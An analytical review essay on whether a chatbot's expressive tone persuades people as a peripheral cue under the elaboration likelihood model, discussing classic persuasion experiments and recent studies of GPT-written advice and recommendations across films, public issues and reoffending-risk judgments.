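In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran tested how people respond when the arguments are unclear. Participants read a favourable description of a fictitious answering machine, the XT-100. The experiment's twelve conditions combined two levels of importance, two sources and three kinds of description.

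To make the task important, the researchers told some participants that they were among a few people being consulted, that their opinions would count heavily and that the machine would go on sale in their area. They told the others that they were part of a large group, that individual opinions did not matter and that the machine would be sold elsewhere. The description supposedly came either from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or from a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture.

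When the task was unimportant, participants liked the machine more if the description came from *Consumer Reports*, and the quality of the arguments made no difference. When it was important, the influence of the source depended on the arguments:

| Description, when the task was important | What influenced attitudes |
|---|---|
| Arguments and source pointed in opposite directions | Arguments only |
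| Arguments and source pointed in the same direction | Both |
| Arguments were ambiguous | Both, with the source also affecting how people interpreted the arguments |

When the description was ambiguous, the source affected participants' attitudes both directly and by making their thoughts about the machine more or less favourable. The source cue therefore influenced even people who cared about the task. Similarly, a patient who reads an ambiguous case for a drug might interpret it more favourably if the chatbot seems trustworthy.

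These results do not show that cues matter as much on important tasks as on unimportant ones, because an effect can be present in both and still be smaller in one. They also may not apply to tone, for two reasons. First, *Consumer Reports* tests products, so a careful reader has good reason to trust it over an advertiser, whereas a friendly greeting is not evidence of whether a drug works. An authoritative tone might be a closer match, if people take it as a sign of expertise. Second, although participants in the important condition had more influence over the outcome, they were still only giving an opinion about an answering machine.

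People who care may also be more selective about which cues they use. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1998 study by Darke and colleagues, who told students that 80% of their peers either supported or opposed compulsory final exams, but gave them no arguments. The figure came from a poll of either 10 or 1,000 students. Students whom the exams would not affect followed the majority whatever the poll's size. Those who expected to take the exams were more persuaded by the large poll than by the small one.

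The students who cared still used the poll, but they took its reliability into account. A patient who cannot judge the evidence on a drug might likewise rely on a cue, such as a mention of a medical body's guidelines, but give very little weight to an expressive tone, as in "I'm so glad you asked!"

### Four decisions

The table compares four decisions someone might ask an AI about. The last two columns give the predicted strength of the cue effect, first from a simple ranking by stakes and then from the elaboration likelihood model. Both predictions assume a typical person in each situation.

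| Decision | Size of the consequences | Who bears them | How much the person cares | Able to judge the reasons? | Cue effect predicted from stakes | Cue effect predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a film | Small | The viewer | A little | Usually | Strong | Strong |
| Rating a stranger's risk of reoffending in a paid survey | Large in court, none in the survey | The defendant | Probably a little | Barely | Weak | Strong |
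| Choosing one's own medication | Large | The patient | A lot | Often not | Weak | Strong |
| A hobbyist choosing a guitar string | Small | The player | A lot | Yes | Strong | Weak |

The two predictions agree only about the film. A bad choice wastes an evening, and although most people could work out whether they would enjoy a slow three-hour drama, they may not bother. A recommendation's cheerful tone could therefore sway them. It might have less effect on someone choosing a film for a first date, who has more reason to think about the choice.

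When researchers pay people a fixed fee to rate a stranger's risk of reoffending in a survey, the ratings don't affect the stranger and the participants lose nothing by being wrong. The stakes are low, even though a court's estimate of the same risk can help decide whether someone goes to prison. Some participants may still try hard out of a sense of fairness. Most will have little idea how to weigh a defendant's age against the number of previous convictions, so even those who try hard may have to rely on cues. If tone influenced their ratings, that would not be evidence against the model. It would also be weak evidence about judges, who are responsible for real decisions and have more experience of making them.

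If the researchers paid a bonus for accurate ratings, participants might care more and would have more reason to think about the advice, but they would be no better at judging it. Under the elaboration likelihood model, the bonus might therefore do little to reduce the influence of tone unless the researchers also taught participants what predicts reoffending.

Choosing a medication has large consequences that the patient bears and cares about, so a ranking by stakes would put tone effects at their weakest here. The elaboration likelihood model predicts weak effects only for patients who can judge the reasons for the advice. A pharmacist with the same illness should be swayed less by a reassuring tone than a patient who has never heard of either drug. That difference should shrink if the chatbot explains the choice in terms both can follow.

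The guitar string is the opposite case. It costs very little, but a keen player may care a lot about how it sounds and know exactly what a heavier gauge or a different metal will do. "You're going to love these!" should have little effect on that player, even though almost nothing is at stake. The same words might sway a parent who is buying the string as a present and has no idea which one to choose.

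Knowledge can also make people harder to persuade by any means. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation supervised by Eagly, reports two experiments on outcome-relevant involvement. In both, involvement made people more sensitive to argument strength, but only if they knew little about the topic. Participants rated their own knowledge in one experiment, and the experimenter varied it in the other. The dissertation suggests that this kind of involvement may not affect firmly established attitudes.

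If a warm tone had no effect on experienced guitarists, it might be because they had already made up their minds. To show that they were weighing the advice, an experimenter would need to find that good reasons could still persuade them.

### The prediction in terms of motivation and ability

If expressive tone works as a favourable peripheral cue, it should sway people more when they lack either the motivation or the ability to judge the reasons behind the advice than when they have both. Higher stakes should reduce this effect only if they make people care more, and mainly among people able to judge the reasons.

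The invented tone effects below, in percentage points, fit this prediction.

| | Cannot judge the reasons | Can judge the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Cares little | 12 | 12 |
| Cares a lot | 12 | 4 |

Suppose an experimenter compares advice about rucksacks with advice about medication. The rucksack buyers care little, so the tone effect among them is 12 points. The patients all care a lot, but only one in ten can judge the reasons. The tone effect is 4 points for those who can and 12 for the rest, so the patients' average is 11.2 points. Most experiments would miss a difference of less than one point between the two decisions, even though people are behaving exactly as the restated prediction says. If half the patients could judge the reasons, their average would be 8 points and the difference would be 4.

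A better experiment would keep the topic the same and vary tone, motivation and ability separately. For example, participants could choose between two savings accounts after reading advice from a chatbot in a warm or a neutral tone. Half would receive the interest on the account they chose, and the other half would choose only for practice. Before reading the advice, half of each group would have a short lesson on how fees and interest rates affect savings, and the rest would have one on an unrelated subject. This gives eight groups. To test whether the size of the consequences also matters, the experimenter could vary the amount of money in the accounts among participants who receive the interest.

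Such an experiment might have to be very large. Suppose tone has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations in every group except people who both care and can judge the reasons, among whom it has none. Detecting that motivation reduces the tone effect among people who can judge the reasons would take about 3,100 of them, as in the earlier calculation for involvement. Showing that motivation reduces the effect more for them than for people who cannot judge the reasons would take about 12,500 participants across the eight groups. A smaller experiment could recruit only people with a real interest in the outcome and vary tone and ability, which would again take about 3,100 participants.

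The experimenter would also need to check that the money and the lesson had the intended effects. Asking participants how much they cared about the decision would help check the effect of the money, and a short quiz could show whether the lesson had worked. A more direct check on elaboration would be to give some participants strong reasons for the recommended account and others weak ones. If the strength of the reasons did not affect people who had both the money and the lesson more than it affected everyone else, they were probably not thinking any harder about the reasons, and their tone effect could not test the prediction.

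## Is expressive tone a peripheral cue?

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo count as an argument any information that helps a person judge a recommendation by the standards that matter to that person, so the same feature of a message can be an argument for one person and a cue for another. They imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows a couple riding through mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. An older smoker who worries about tar will look for arguments in the list. A teenage smoker who wants to impress friends may find a better argument in the scenery, because a rugged image is part of what the brand offers. For people who don't smoke, either could act as a cue. The scenery might make the brand briefly appealing, or the number of reasons might lead them to assume the brand is good.

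Snyder and DeBono applied a similar idea to wording in 1985. One of their coffee advertisements promised to "make a chilly night become a cozy evening", while another had the same picture but described the coffee's flavours. People who care a lot about the image they project were willing to pay more for products with atmospheric advertisements, and other people preferred the factual kind. Petty and Cacioppo think both groups were weighing the product's merits but disagreed about what those were. Someone who responds to evocative wording may therefore be thinking carefully.

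This casts doubt on the premise that expressive tone works as a favourable peripheral cue. The same cheerful sentence could be a cue for one person and an argument for another, so its influence won't necessarily weaken as people become more involved.

### Shampoo and comedy films

In the 1980 shampoo experiment, as Petty and colleagues describe it, involved participants believed that the shampoo would be available in their area, and the others did not. Argument quality mattered more to the involved participants, as the model predicts, but attractive endorsers were equally persuasive to both groups. With attractiveness in place of tone, T(low) − T(high) was therefore about zero. Attractiveness may have served as a peripheral cue for the less involved participants and as evidence about the shampoo for the more involved ones.

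Petty and Cacioppo suggested that the endorsers' hair served as evidence of what the shampoo does. If so, it did that only for some participants. Those who could buy the shampoo may have examined the hair as evidence, while those who couldn't may have liked the shampoo because they liked how the endorsers looked. On this account, two different processes happened to produce effects of the same size, and nobody could have distinguished them using the attitude ratings alone.

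Another possible explanation is that the prospect of seeing the shampoo in shops made people care enough to notice the arguments but not enough to ignore an attractive face. Participants in that experiment learned only whether the product would be sold nearby, whereas the later razor experiment also offered students in the high-involvement group a free razor.

Lively wording about a comedy film could act as either a peripheral cue or an argument. If a chatbot's description of the film makes people laugh, those who hardly care what they watch may choose it because the laugh put them in a good mood. Someone choosing more carefully may reason that a film with such a funny description is probably funny too, especially if the description borrows one of its jokes. The chatbot's own wit is rather poor evidence, since the film's writers had nothing to do with it, and some careful readers will notice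 this. But the wording still acts as an argument for people who take it as evidence that the film is funny.

People sometimes treat their feelings as evidence. *Emotion and persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2015) describes a 1997 experiment by Martin and colleagues in which happy or sad people read a happy or sad story. They rated the story more highly when their mood matched the feeling the story should produce, so sad people liked the sad story more than happy people did. If sadness had acted as a simple cue, it would have lowered the ratings of both stories. A playful tone might similarly help a recommendation for a comedy and hurt one for a war drama, even among people who think hard about what to watch.

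This complicates any experiment that compares tone effects across topics. Lively wording is somewhat relevant to whether a comedy is worth watching, but hardly relevant to whether a mortgage is worth signing. If it sways people more about the comedy, that might be because they treat tone as an argument for the film, rather than because less is at stake. An experimenter could check this by using only comedies and varying how much people care about the choice. As people care more, the effect of tone should shrink if tone is a cue and grow if it is an argument.

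### Five roles for tone

Petty and Cacioppo originally listed four roles. Later versions of the model added a fifth, affecting how much people trust their own thoughts. The table applies all five roles to expressive tone.

| Role of tone | Low involvement | High involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Peripheral cue | Makes people like the recommendation, whatever the reasons | Little effect |
| Argument | Little effect | Helps if people take the tone as evidence for the recommendation, and harms if they take it as evidence against |
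| Bias on thinking | Little effect | Makes people interpret the reasons more favourably |
| Change in the amount of thinking | Can draw people into the reasons, which helps good advice and harms bad advice | Can distract people from the reasons, which harms good advice and helps bad advice |
| Change in trust in one's own thoughts | Little effect | Makes people rely more on their thoughts about the advice, favourable or not |

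The row on the amount of thinking simplifies the theory, in which this role matters most when nothing else has settled how hard people will think. Sparks and Areni, in *Style Versus Substance*, explain why the results tend to match the table anyway. A feature of a message can increase thinking mainly among people who would otherwise think little and reduce it mainly among those who would otherwise think a lot.

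A cue should therefore produce the predicted pattern, but if the advice is good, a tone that changes how much people think could produce it too. Suppose enthusiastic wording gets uninvolved people to read well-made reasons, raising their agreement by 8 percentage points, and distracts involved people from the same reasons, lowering theirs by 4. T(low) is then 8 points and T(low) − T(high) is 12, both positive as predicted, even though the tone has not acted as a cue. Distinguishing the two roles requires an experiment that also includes badly reasoned advice.

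When people read a message, they rely more on their thoughts about it if they are confident in those thoughts. Psychologists call this validation. *Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) describes an experiment in which people read strong or weak arguments for a new pain relief product called Confrin. Only afterwards did they learn that the information came from a federal agency or from a 14-year-old's school report. Naming the agency as the source made people more favourable to Confrin if they had read strong arguments, but less favourable if they had read weak ones, because it made them more confident in their own objections.

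A follow-up experiment found that a credible source had this effect on confidence only when people were thinking hard and learned about the source after the message. Timing could matter for tone as well. A chatbot's warm greeting comes before its reasons, but an enthusiastic sign-off such as "You can feel great about this one!" comes after them. If the sign-off had the same effect as the federal agency, it would make a careful mortgage buyer surer that good advice was good and bad advice was bad. An experimenter could test this by moving the same sentence from the end of the advice to the beginning.

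### Cheerful moods

If friendly wording works by putting people in a good mood, research on mood should indicate how the wording's effect changes with involvement. Petty, Schumann and colleagues reported two experiments in *Positive mood and persuasion* (1993). One compared people who differ in how much they enjoy thinking, and the other varied the relevance of the message.

In the experiment on relevance, people watched a humorous or a neutral television programme that contained an advertisement for a pen. Some expected to choose a free pen afterwards, and the others expected to choose some coffee. The humorous programme made both groups like the pen more. It did this by making the thoughts of people choosing a pen more favourable, while it affected the attitudes of people choosing coffee directly.

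Good moods therefore acted as a cue at low involvement, as the premise requires, but they still had an effect at high involvement. Petty and Briñol write that emotion can have as large an effect when people think carefully as when they don't, or even a larger one. This is a considerable problem for the prediction about AI advice, which requires the total effect of tone to shrink as involvement rises. Petty and Briñol also cite a 2011 review that found a dozen studies in which feelings were more likely to have a simple, direct effect on people who were thinking less. Both findings can be true, because an indirect effect through people's thoughts can replace the direct one as they think more.

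The indirect effect also depends on what the advice says. In a 1994 experiment by Wegener, Petty and Klein, people who enjoy thinking judged good consequences more likely and bad ones less likely when they were happy. A message about the benefits of adopting a policy, such as living longer after giving up smoking, persuaded them more when they were happy than when they were sad, while a message about the harm of not adopting it persuaded them less. For a careful mortgage buyer, a cheerful tone might therefore make "you'll save money with a fixed rate" more convincing and "you could lose your home with a variable rate" less so. An experimenter who averaged the results for both kinds of message might find no effect of tone.

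Mood can also affect how carefully people read. Happy people often scrutinise a message less than sad people do, although they can scrutinise it more when it is uplifting and they already agree with it. One explanation is that happy people avoid thinking about anything that might spoil their mood. If so, a cheerful greeting could make people skim the news that they can't afford a loan.

All of this assumes that a chatbot's wording changes people's moods. Results from mood experiments probably overstate what a friendly greeting can do, because a comedy programme lasts for minutes, while "Ooh, a new rucksack, how exciting!" takes two seconds to read.

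### Rhetorical questions, jokes and hesitations

Experiments that vary the wording itself come closer to testing tone. Rhetorical questions, for example, add force to a message without adding reasons. In the 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker, they made uninvolved people think more and involved people think less, which suggests that wording can do more than act as a cue.

In *Rhetorical Question Use and Resistance to Persuasion*, Blankenship and Craig (2006) gave 115 students an editorial in favour of nuclear power, a topic of low to moderate relevance to them. In half the editorials, each of the three paragraphs ended with a question such as "Wouldn't you agree...?" The rest made the same points as statements. The table gives average attitudes to nuclear power on a nine-point scale.

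| Wording | Weak arguments | Strong arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 6.11 | 6.43 |
| With rhetorical questions | 5.30 | 6.66 |
| Difference | −0.81 | 0.23 |

The rhetorical questions reduced agreement when the arguments were weak and barely increased it when they were strong. This is what one would expect if the questions made people think more, whereas a favourable cue would have raised agreement in both cases. The interaction between wording and argument quality was significant (p = 0.031), but the sample was small and the thoughts students listed did not clearly show the same pattern. In a second experiment, people who had read the version with rhetorical questions better resisted an opposing message, as the model predicts when people have thought about the arguments.

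Humour may also affect how much people think. Briñol and Petty cite a 1999 study in which jokes and cartoons increased elaboration when people were otherwise thinking little and disrupted it when they were thinking a lot. In a later experiment, they and a colleague asked some people to read a message for fun and others to read it for information. Reading for fun made argument quality matter more to people with little reason to think, and less to people who expected a large reward for their analysis. Extreme wording can also make people attend more closely to the arguments and, if those arguments are strong, more willing to sign a petition. It is therefore at least as plausible that humorous and passionate tones change how much people think as that they act as simple cues.

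Much of the research relevant to an authoritative tone concerns its opposite, the hesitant style that O'Barr identified in courtroom transcripts. Hesitant speakers use fillers ("you know"), hedges ("I guess", "kind of") and tag questions ("isn't it?"), and listeners rate them as less competent and credible. The effect on persuasion is less consistent. In 1998, Sparks, Areni and Cox found that hesitant speech made a message less persuasive when people heard a recording of it, but not when they read a transcript. In later work, Sparks and Areni did find effects with written transcripts.

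Sparks and Areni then tested whether hesitant language works differently depending on people's ability to process a message. They gave 118 business students a transcript of about 600 words in which a man recommended a fictitious computer scanner. Half had five minutes to read it and half had twenty seconds. The researchers expected hesitant language to act as a cue for the hurried readers, who would judge the man rather than his arguments. They thought unhurried readers might find his arguments less convincing because he sounded unsure of them, or be too distracted by his manner to weigh them properly.

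The results supported the idea that style plays several roles, which depend partly on ability. But each of the eight groups had only about 15 students, too few to measure any single role precisely. The experiment also compared hesitant language with fluent language, and a chatbot's neutral advice is usually fluent already, so making it sound more authoritative may have less effect than removing a witness's "you know."

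Even so, an authoritative tone may still influence careful readers who take confidence as a sign that advice is well founded. Blankenship and Craig (2007) point out that tag questions do not necessarily make every speaker seem weak, so the impression a tone gives may not be fixed.

### Changing the tone without changing the advice

An advertiser can swap a celebrity's photograph for an ordinary person's without changing the arguments. Tone is harder to isolate because, as Sparks and Areni note, speaking style is part of the arguments themselves. The problem is worse when a language model does the rewriting, because a model asked for a warmer version of some mortgage advice may change more than the tone.

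The new version will often be longer, and people who aren't scrutinising the arguments may be impressed by how many there are. It may also be easier to read, which would let people judge reasons they couldn't judge before. Changes in confidence are harder to spot. If "this could save you £400" becomes "this will save you £400", the claim is stronger, and someone who finds the advice more persuasive may be responding to the claim rather than the tone. The model may also add or drop reasons, as in OpenAI's sample answers about job interviews.

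Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) give an example of how much this can matter in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*. Their three experiments in China included 618 people after exclusions. In the first, GPT-4 wrote advertisements for smartwatches and flu vaccination, with separate versions for people high or low in openness to new experiences and for people high or low in conscientiousness. Participants read the versions in pairs and rated which was more persuasive. The researchers expected people who scored high on a trait to favour the version for high scorers more than low scorers did. This happened clearly in only one of the four combinations of topic and trait, the vaccine advertisements based on conscientiousness.

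Xu and colleagues examined the texts and found that GPT-4 had changed the content as well as the style. The smartwatch advertisement for down-to-earth people mentioned health data, calls and payments. The one for artistic people called the watch "a timepiece of art" and left those functions out. People may therefore have chosen between the advertisements based on whether they wanted a useful watch or a pretty one, regardless of the writing style.

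In the second experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 which core features to include in every version. The smartwatch advertisements, for example, all had to cover health monitoring, calls and payments. The expected preferences now appeared in nearly every comparison, and high and low scorers mostly differed by 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations. In a third experiment, the researchers extended the method to five other topics, including a music festival and donations for disaster relief, and found significant effects in 16 of 18 tests.

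Differences in content can also make people's reactions to style look stronger than they are. In the first experiment, participants overall strongly preferred the down-to-earth vaccine advertisement to the artistic one, by 0.82 to 1.01 standard deviations. Once both versions covered the same core features, the preference was 0.41 to 0.43 standard deviations. Perhaps half of the apparent dislike of artistic wording was a response to differences in content.

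Fixing the content may not fully explain these changes. The two experiments had different participants, and the new smartwatch instructions also included an instruction about style, telling GPT-4 to avoid overly flashy language. The content also still differed, with one smartwatch advertisement praising "cutting-edge technology" and the other a "classic look". Xu and colleagues did not vary involvement, and they asked participants which text was more persuasive but did not measure whether either text changed their behavior. Their experiments are more useful as a warning about AI-written materials than as evidence on whether tone is a cue.

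A stricter method would keep the original advice word for word and put all the expressive wording in separate sentences before and after it. The neutral version would have filler of the same length, such as "Here is some information about your two options." Using several different greetings would help keep one unusually charming or irritating greeting from skewing the results. This method works well for warmth but not for authority, because a tone is authoritative mostly because it sounds certain, and removing every difference in certainty would leave little to test. It may be better to let certainty vary and ask people how likely they think the promised benefits are. If an authoritative tone works by making the benefits seem more likely, it is more than a simple cue.

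### When expressive tone puts people off

The premise also requires tone to be a favourable cue, which it may not always be. *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language* reports that people who want to persuade shift towards more emotional language, even when an emotional appeal may not be the best choice. Readers who have noticed this habit might take "You absolutely have to see this!" as a sales pitch. The research is about persuaders, however, so it does not establish that readers become suspicious.

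If readers suspect that an expressive tone is meant to sell them something, those with more at stake may react more strongly. Someone choosing a rucksack might enjoy the enthusiasm, while someone choosing a mortgage wonders what the bank behind the chatbot stands to gain. Petty and Briñol describe how people who think their feelings are biasing them may try to correct for it, and can overshoot and end up less favourable than if they had felt nothing. In that case, tone would help with the rucksack and harm with the mortgage. This fits the prediction that tone helps more when little is at stake, but the mortgage buyer would be reacting against the tone, whereas someone who simply weighs the reasons would ignore it.

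An expressive tone can also seem wrong for its subject. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, people preferred some styles for some topics regardless of their own personalities. They liked an outgoing style for the music festival, by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations, and a kind and considerate one for disaster donations, by about half a standard deviation. For vaccination they wanted plain and responsible wording. They also preferred the down-to-earth version for smartwatches, which a dislike of lively writing about serious subjects would not explain. They may just want the style to match what they expect of the product.

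An experiment that compares advice about a festival with advice about a vaccine could find that a lively tone makes the first more persuasive and the second less so, even if people care equally about both topics. Asking a separate group how well each tone suits each topic would help detect this.

Some expressive tones are meant to be unpleasant. A passionate warning about a drug interaction, for example, may frighten people. Petty and Briñol argue that frightening messages should work badly when people are thinking little, because the bad feeling carries over to the recommendation. They work better when people think through the danger and see that following the advice would avoid it. The elaboration likelihood model thus predicts that an alarmed tone, unlike a friendly one, will have more influence on people who are thinking carefully.

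Warmth may also seem false when it comes from a machine. When a chatbot says "I'm so excited for you!", many people will doubt that it has feelings. Some ChatGPT users complained about its tone in 2025, but their complaints don't show whether they found the warmth insincere or followed the advice any less. An experiment could give people either warm or neutral advice, and tell half of each group that a person wrote it and the other half that a chatbot did. If warmth helped less when people believed a chatbot was the author, and neutral advice did equally well either way, doubts about sincerity would be a likely explanation.

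Such doubts might grow with involvement, if people have to stop and think before the warmth seems insincere. But a gushing reply can also irritate someone instantly. It would then be a negative cue, and the elaboration likelihood model predicts that it would reduce persuasion most among people who care least about the decision.

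## Six tones across films, public issues and reoffending risk

Okoso, Koide and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Tone-Aware Explanations in Recommender Systems*, started from a very similar prediction, though they did not take it from the elaboration likelihood model. They expected tone to matter more for films than for home products, with hotels somewhere in between. A coffee maker costs more than a film and is used for years, so they thought buyers would care more about its details than about the wording.

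They had OpenAI's GPT-4 invent films, hotels and products, describe them, and rewrite each description in several tones. Each of 470 people then compared 15 pairs of descriptions from one category, answering ten questions about each pair, such as which description was more convincing and which made the system seem honest.

Tone mattered least for films. At least one other tone beat neutral wording on nine of the ten questions about hotels, three of those about products and one of those about films. People found romantic and formal wording more convincing than neutral wording for hotels and products, but no tone was significantly more convincing than neutral wording for films.

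This is roughly the reverse of what the researchers expected, although they did not test whether the effects differed between categories. Their method may also exaggerate the influence of tone, since anyone comparing two versions side by side is bound to notice the wording. Another 139 people compared the rewritten descriptions with the originals, and the attractive, humorous and romantic versions seemed to have gained the most detail, even though GPT-4 was supposed to change only the tone. Some people may have preferred the livelier hotel descriptions because they seemed more informative.

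### Three phases

People may find a description more convincing without acting on it. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) therefore tested whether tone changes the answers people give. They chose three tasks that they thought carried increasing levels of risk: choosing films, forming opinions on public issues, and predicting whether defendants would reoffend. They expected wording to matter about as much as content in entertainment, but less than content in fields such as law and medicine. They did not ask participants how much seemed to be at stake.

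Each participant, a paid online worker, did one of the tasks in three phases. They first answered without help from an AI. They then saw the same items with an AI-written text in a neutral tone, and finally with the text in a tone that the researchers had randomly assigned to them.

| Task | People | Items per person | AI-written text | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 292 | 7 invented films | An advertisement | Wish to watch the film (1–7) |
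| Public issues | 338 | 5 questions, such as whether zoos should exist | An argument in favour | Agreement, confidence and own knowledge (1–7 each) |
| Reoffending | 215 | 10 defendants from Florida | A risk score with reasons | Risk of reoffending within two years (1–10) and confidence (1–7) |

The study used six tones, five for each task. Every task had neutral, formal, authoritative and humorous versions, and the fifth was romantic for films and casual for the other two tasks. One group in each task got the neutral text again in the third phase, so the researchers could see how much people changed their answers simply because they were asked again.

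One defendant was 51, faced a drink-driving charge and had one earlier offence. The neutral text predicted "a low risk of recidivism" because of the defendant's age and short criminal record, and added that the charge raised it slightly. The humorous text began, "At 51, this person's more into knitting than committing crimes", and said the charge "adds a sprinkle of risk".

The researchers told GPT-4o, which wrote the texts, to keep the content the same in every tone, but some claims were stronger in one tone than in another. In the formal version, the drink-driving charge raised the risk "moderately" instead of slightly. In a text on student loans, cancelling debt "can reduce financial stress" in the neutral version but "will decisively reduce" it in the authoritative one.

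### How the ratings changed

For films and public issues, Okoso and colleagues subtracted each person's second-phase rating from their third-phase rating and averaged the differences over all the items. They tested whether these averages differed between the five tone groups.

For films, tone had no significant overall effect (F = 1.60, p = 0.18). Ratings rose slightly in the formal, authoritative and humorous groups, but chance could easily explain this. The neutral advertisements had made no difference on average either. Participants could already see each film's poster, genre and plot, and many said that the advertisement told them too little to be useful.

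For public issues, the neutral arguments had raised agreement in the second phase, and tone then had a clear effect (F = 4.40, p = 0.002). It explained about 5% of the variation in how far people's answers moved. The effect came from humour, which lowered agreement. The humorous group differed significantly from the neutral (p = 0.006), formal (p = 0.007) and authoritative (p = 0.020) groups, and no other pair did. The humorous text on student loans compared cancelling the debt to "a financial spa day", which may have put off people who wanted to know who would pay for it. Tone also affected confidence (F = 2.45, p = 0.046), though no two groups clearly differed, and it had no significant effect on how much people thought they knew.

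In the reoffending task, people changed their ratings by more than one point out of ten on average when they first saw the AI's score and its reasons. Changing the tone then made almost no difference to the ratings (F = 0.17, p = 0.95). It had a small effect on confidence (F = 2.52, p = 0.042), but again no two groups differed significantly. The difference between the casual and neutral groups was closest to significance (p = 0.072).

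These results do not look like the predicted pattern. The task with the lowest stakes showed no overall tone effect, and the clearest effect in any task was negative. Humour does satisfy the inequality T(low) − T(high) > 0 if films count as low stakes and public issues as higher, because it raised film ratings slightly and lowered agreement on public issues. But as in invented result D, the inequality holds mainly because the tone put people off when more was at stake.

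However, the lack of an effect for films is fairly weak evidence. The researchers planned for about 50 people in each group, which they judged enough to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. If a tone improved ratings by only 0.2 standard deviations over neutral wording, a comparison of two groups of 50 would have about a one in six chance of detecting it. Some of the reoffending groups were smaller, with as few as 35 people. The researchers also tested only whether the five groups differed in any way, and that test was not designed to pick up a small benefit shared by several expressive tones.

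### Age and gender

Men tended to raise their film ratings after reading a romantic advertisement, while women tended to lower theirs. The interaction between tone and gender was barely significant (F = 2.44, p = 0.047), and the gender difference in the romantic group was not significant (p = 0.12). In the reoffending task, the interaction was stronger (F = 3.27, p = 0.013). Women changed their risk ratings more than men did after reading an authoritative text, but this difference was also not significant (p = 0.067). For public issues, gender made no significant difference.

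Okoso and colleagues conclude that older people are more susceptible to tone. The main evidence is that older participants tended to raise their film ratings after formal advertisements (r = 0.31, p = 0.033) and lower them after romantic ones (r = −0.31, p = 0.046). Age explains about a tenth of the variation in each group.

These were the only two significant correlations out of 180, which covered age and five personality traits for each of five tones and six outcomes. The researchers adjusted the p-values for multiple testing, but the published figures match an adjustment for only the five tones. If they had adjusted for all 30 correlations in the film task, neither result would be significant.

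Their other evidence on age is weaker. In the reoffending task, older people changed their ratings less after formal and neutral texts, but the difference was not significant. Okoso and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the AI. Yet they also say that a bigger change in this task means a bigger influence of tone, so by their own measure tone influenced older people less.

None of the personality traits had a significant effect. In Okoso and colleagues' earlier study, extroverts responded more favourably than other people to expressive descriptions of films and hotels. The researchers suggest that extroverts may like an expressive system but still stick to their own opinions. The results could also differ because participants in the earlier study compared two tones directly.

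### What participants said about tone

People often disagreed about the same tone. One participant rated films higher after romantic advertisements because the language was richer, while another found it "overdone" and lost interest. In the reoffending task, one person said the casual text "felt like talking to a colleague", and another called it inappropriate for such a serious topic. Some thought light-hearted wording made the AI seem biased. One reader found the authoritative text "persuasive and logical", but another felt its extreme language undermined its accuracy.

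Disagreements like these could hide real effects. If romantic wording raises some people's film ratings and lowers other people's by the same amount, the average doesn't change, even though tone has influenced both groups. To detect that influence, an experimenter would need to know in advance who likes which tone.

This cannot be the whole explanation for the reoffending task, where the researchers counted changes in either direction. Of the 135 people who noticed the change of tone and gave a relevant answer, 55 (41%) said it had affected their decisions, the same share as for public issues (74 of 179). If tone had changed that many people's risk ratings, the groups that got a new tone should have changed their ratings more than the group that got the neutral text twice, but they did not. Perhaps tone affected how people felt about the explanation, or how confident they were, and they assumed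 it had affected their ratings too.

The researchers also asked how people felt about AI adjusting its style. The most common worry, which 61 of the 845 participants raised, was that someone could use tone to manipulate people or that tone could introduce bias. Another 31 said that the wrong tone could make an AI less credible. However, 39 expected changes of tone to make information clearer, and 35 thought such changes could create empathy or make recommendations more appealing. Most participants had just seen the same text in two different tones, so they may have been more suspicious than people who see only one version.

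### The role of the AI

Okoso and colleagues explain the differences between tasks mainly by the AI's role in each, which affects how people use its explanations. They describe the AI in the film task as an assistant. People wanted to know whether a film suited their taste, so they paid attention to the plot and genre and largely ignored the advertisement. Some also found it unnatural for a machine without feelings to promote a film.

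On public issues, the AI offered a second opinion. The researchers suggest that people used its tone to judge whether the opinion was trustworthy, and that jokes made the opinion seem less serious. Under the elaboration likelihood model, humour may have acted as a negative cue, or people may have thought about the tone and taken it as a sign of a weak case.

In the reoffending task, the AI acted as an expert. The researchers used participants' comments to identify three ways people treated its advice. Some made their own prediction first, then checked it against the AI's score, and probably ignored the reasons if the two agreed. Others read the AI's prediction first and combined it with the defendant's profile and their own opinions, so tone had more chance to influence them. A third group relied on the profile and took little notice of the AI.

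This account is plausible, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the results. Each role also appears in only one task, so they cannot separate the effect of the AI's role from that of the topic or the stakes. To do that, they could have presented the same advice about a defendant as an expert's assessment to some people and as a second opinion to others.

The account also leads to different predictions from the elaboration likelihood model. Okoso and colleagues expect tone to matter when people ask an AI for a second opinion on their health, investments or career. They add that it could be crucial in medical diagnoses and personal loans, because people directly affected by a decision are less likely to ignore the explanation. According to the elaboration likelihood model, these people also have more reason to weigh the arguments, and those able to do so should be less influenced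 by tone. Both ideas could be partly right. Tone can't influence someone who skips the explanation, so raising the stakes might at first increase its effect by getting people to read, then reduce it as they start to scrutinise the reasons.

### Why the results cannot refute the model

The three tasks differ in more than their stakes. An advertisement for a film, an argument about zoos and a risk score for a defendant are different kinds of text, and people may think a different tone suits each. The public issues also included student debt and compulsory vaccination, which involve strongly held values for many people. Johnson and Eagly found that people are harder to persuade, even with good arguments, when their values are involved. Any of these differences could have changed the effect of tone.

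The researchers also didn't compare the tasks statistically, so the significant effect on public issues and the non-significant one on films may not really differ. This would have been fairly easy to test, because both tasks used seven-point scales and shared four tones.

The stakes for participants may hardly have varied. In the reoffending task, the raters faced no consequences for their answers. Nobody could watch the films, because GPT-4o had made them up. Stating an opinion on school uniforms or zoos in a survey doesn't change the rules. If all three tasks had low stakes for the people doing them, we can learn little from the study about what happens when stakes rise.

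If expressive tone works as a favourable cue, people with little to gain or lose should be especially open to it. Yet no tone reliably made them more favourable to a film or an issue. This is evidence against the third premise of the argument, though the small groups and the order of the texts weaken that evidence.

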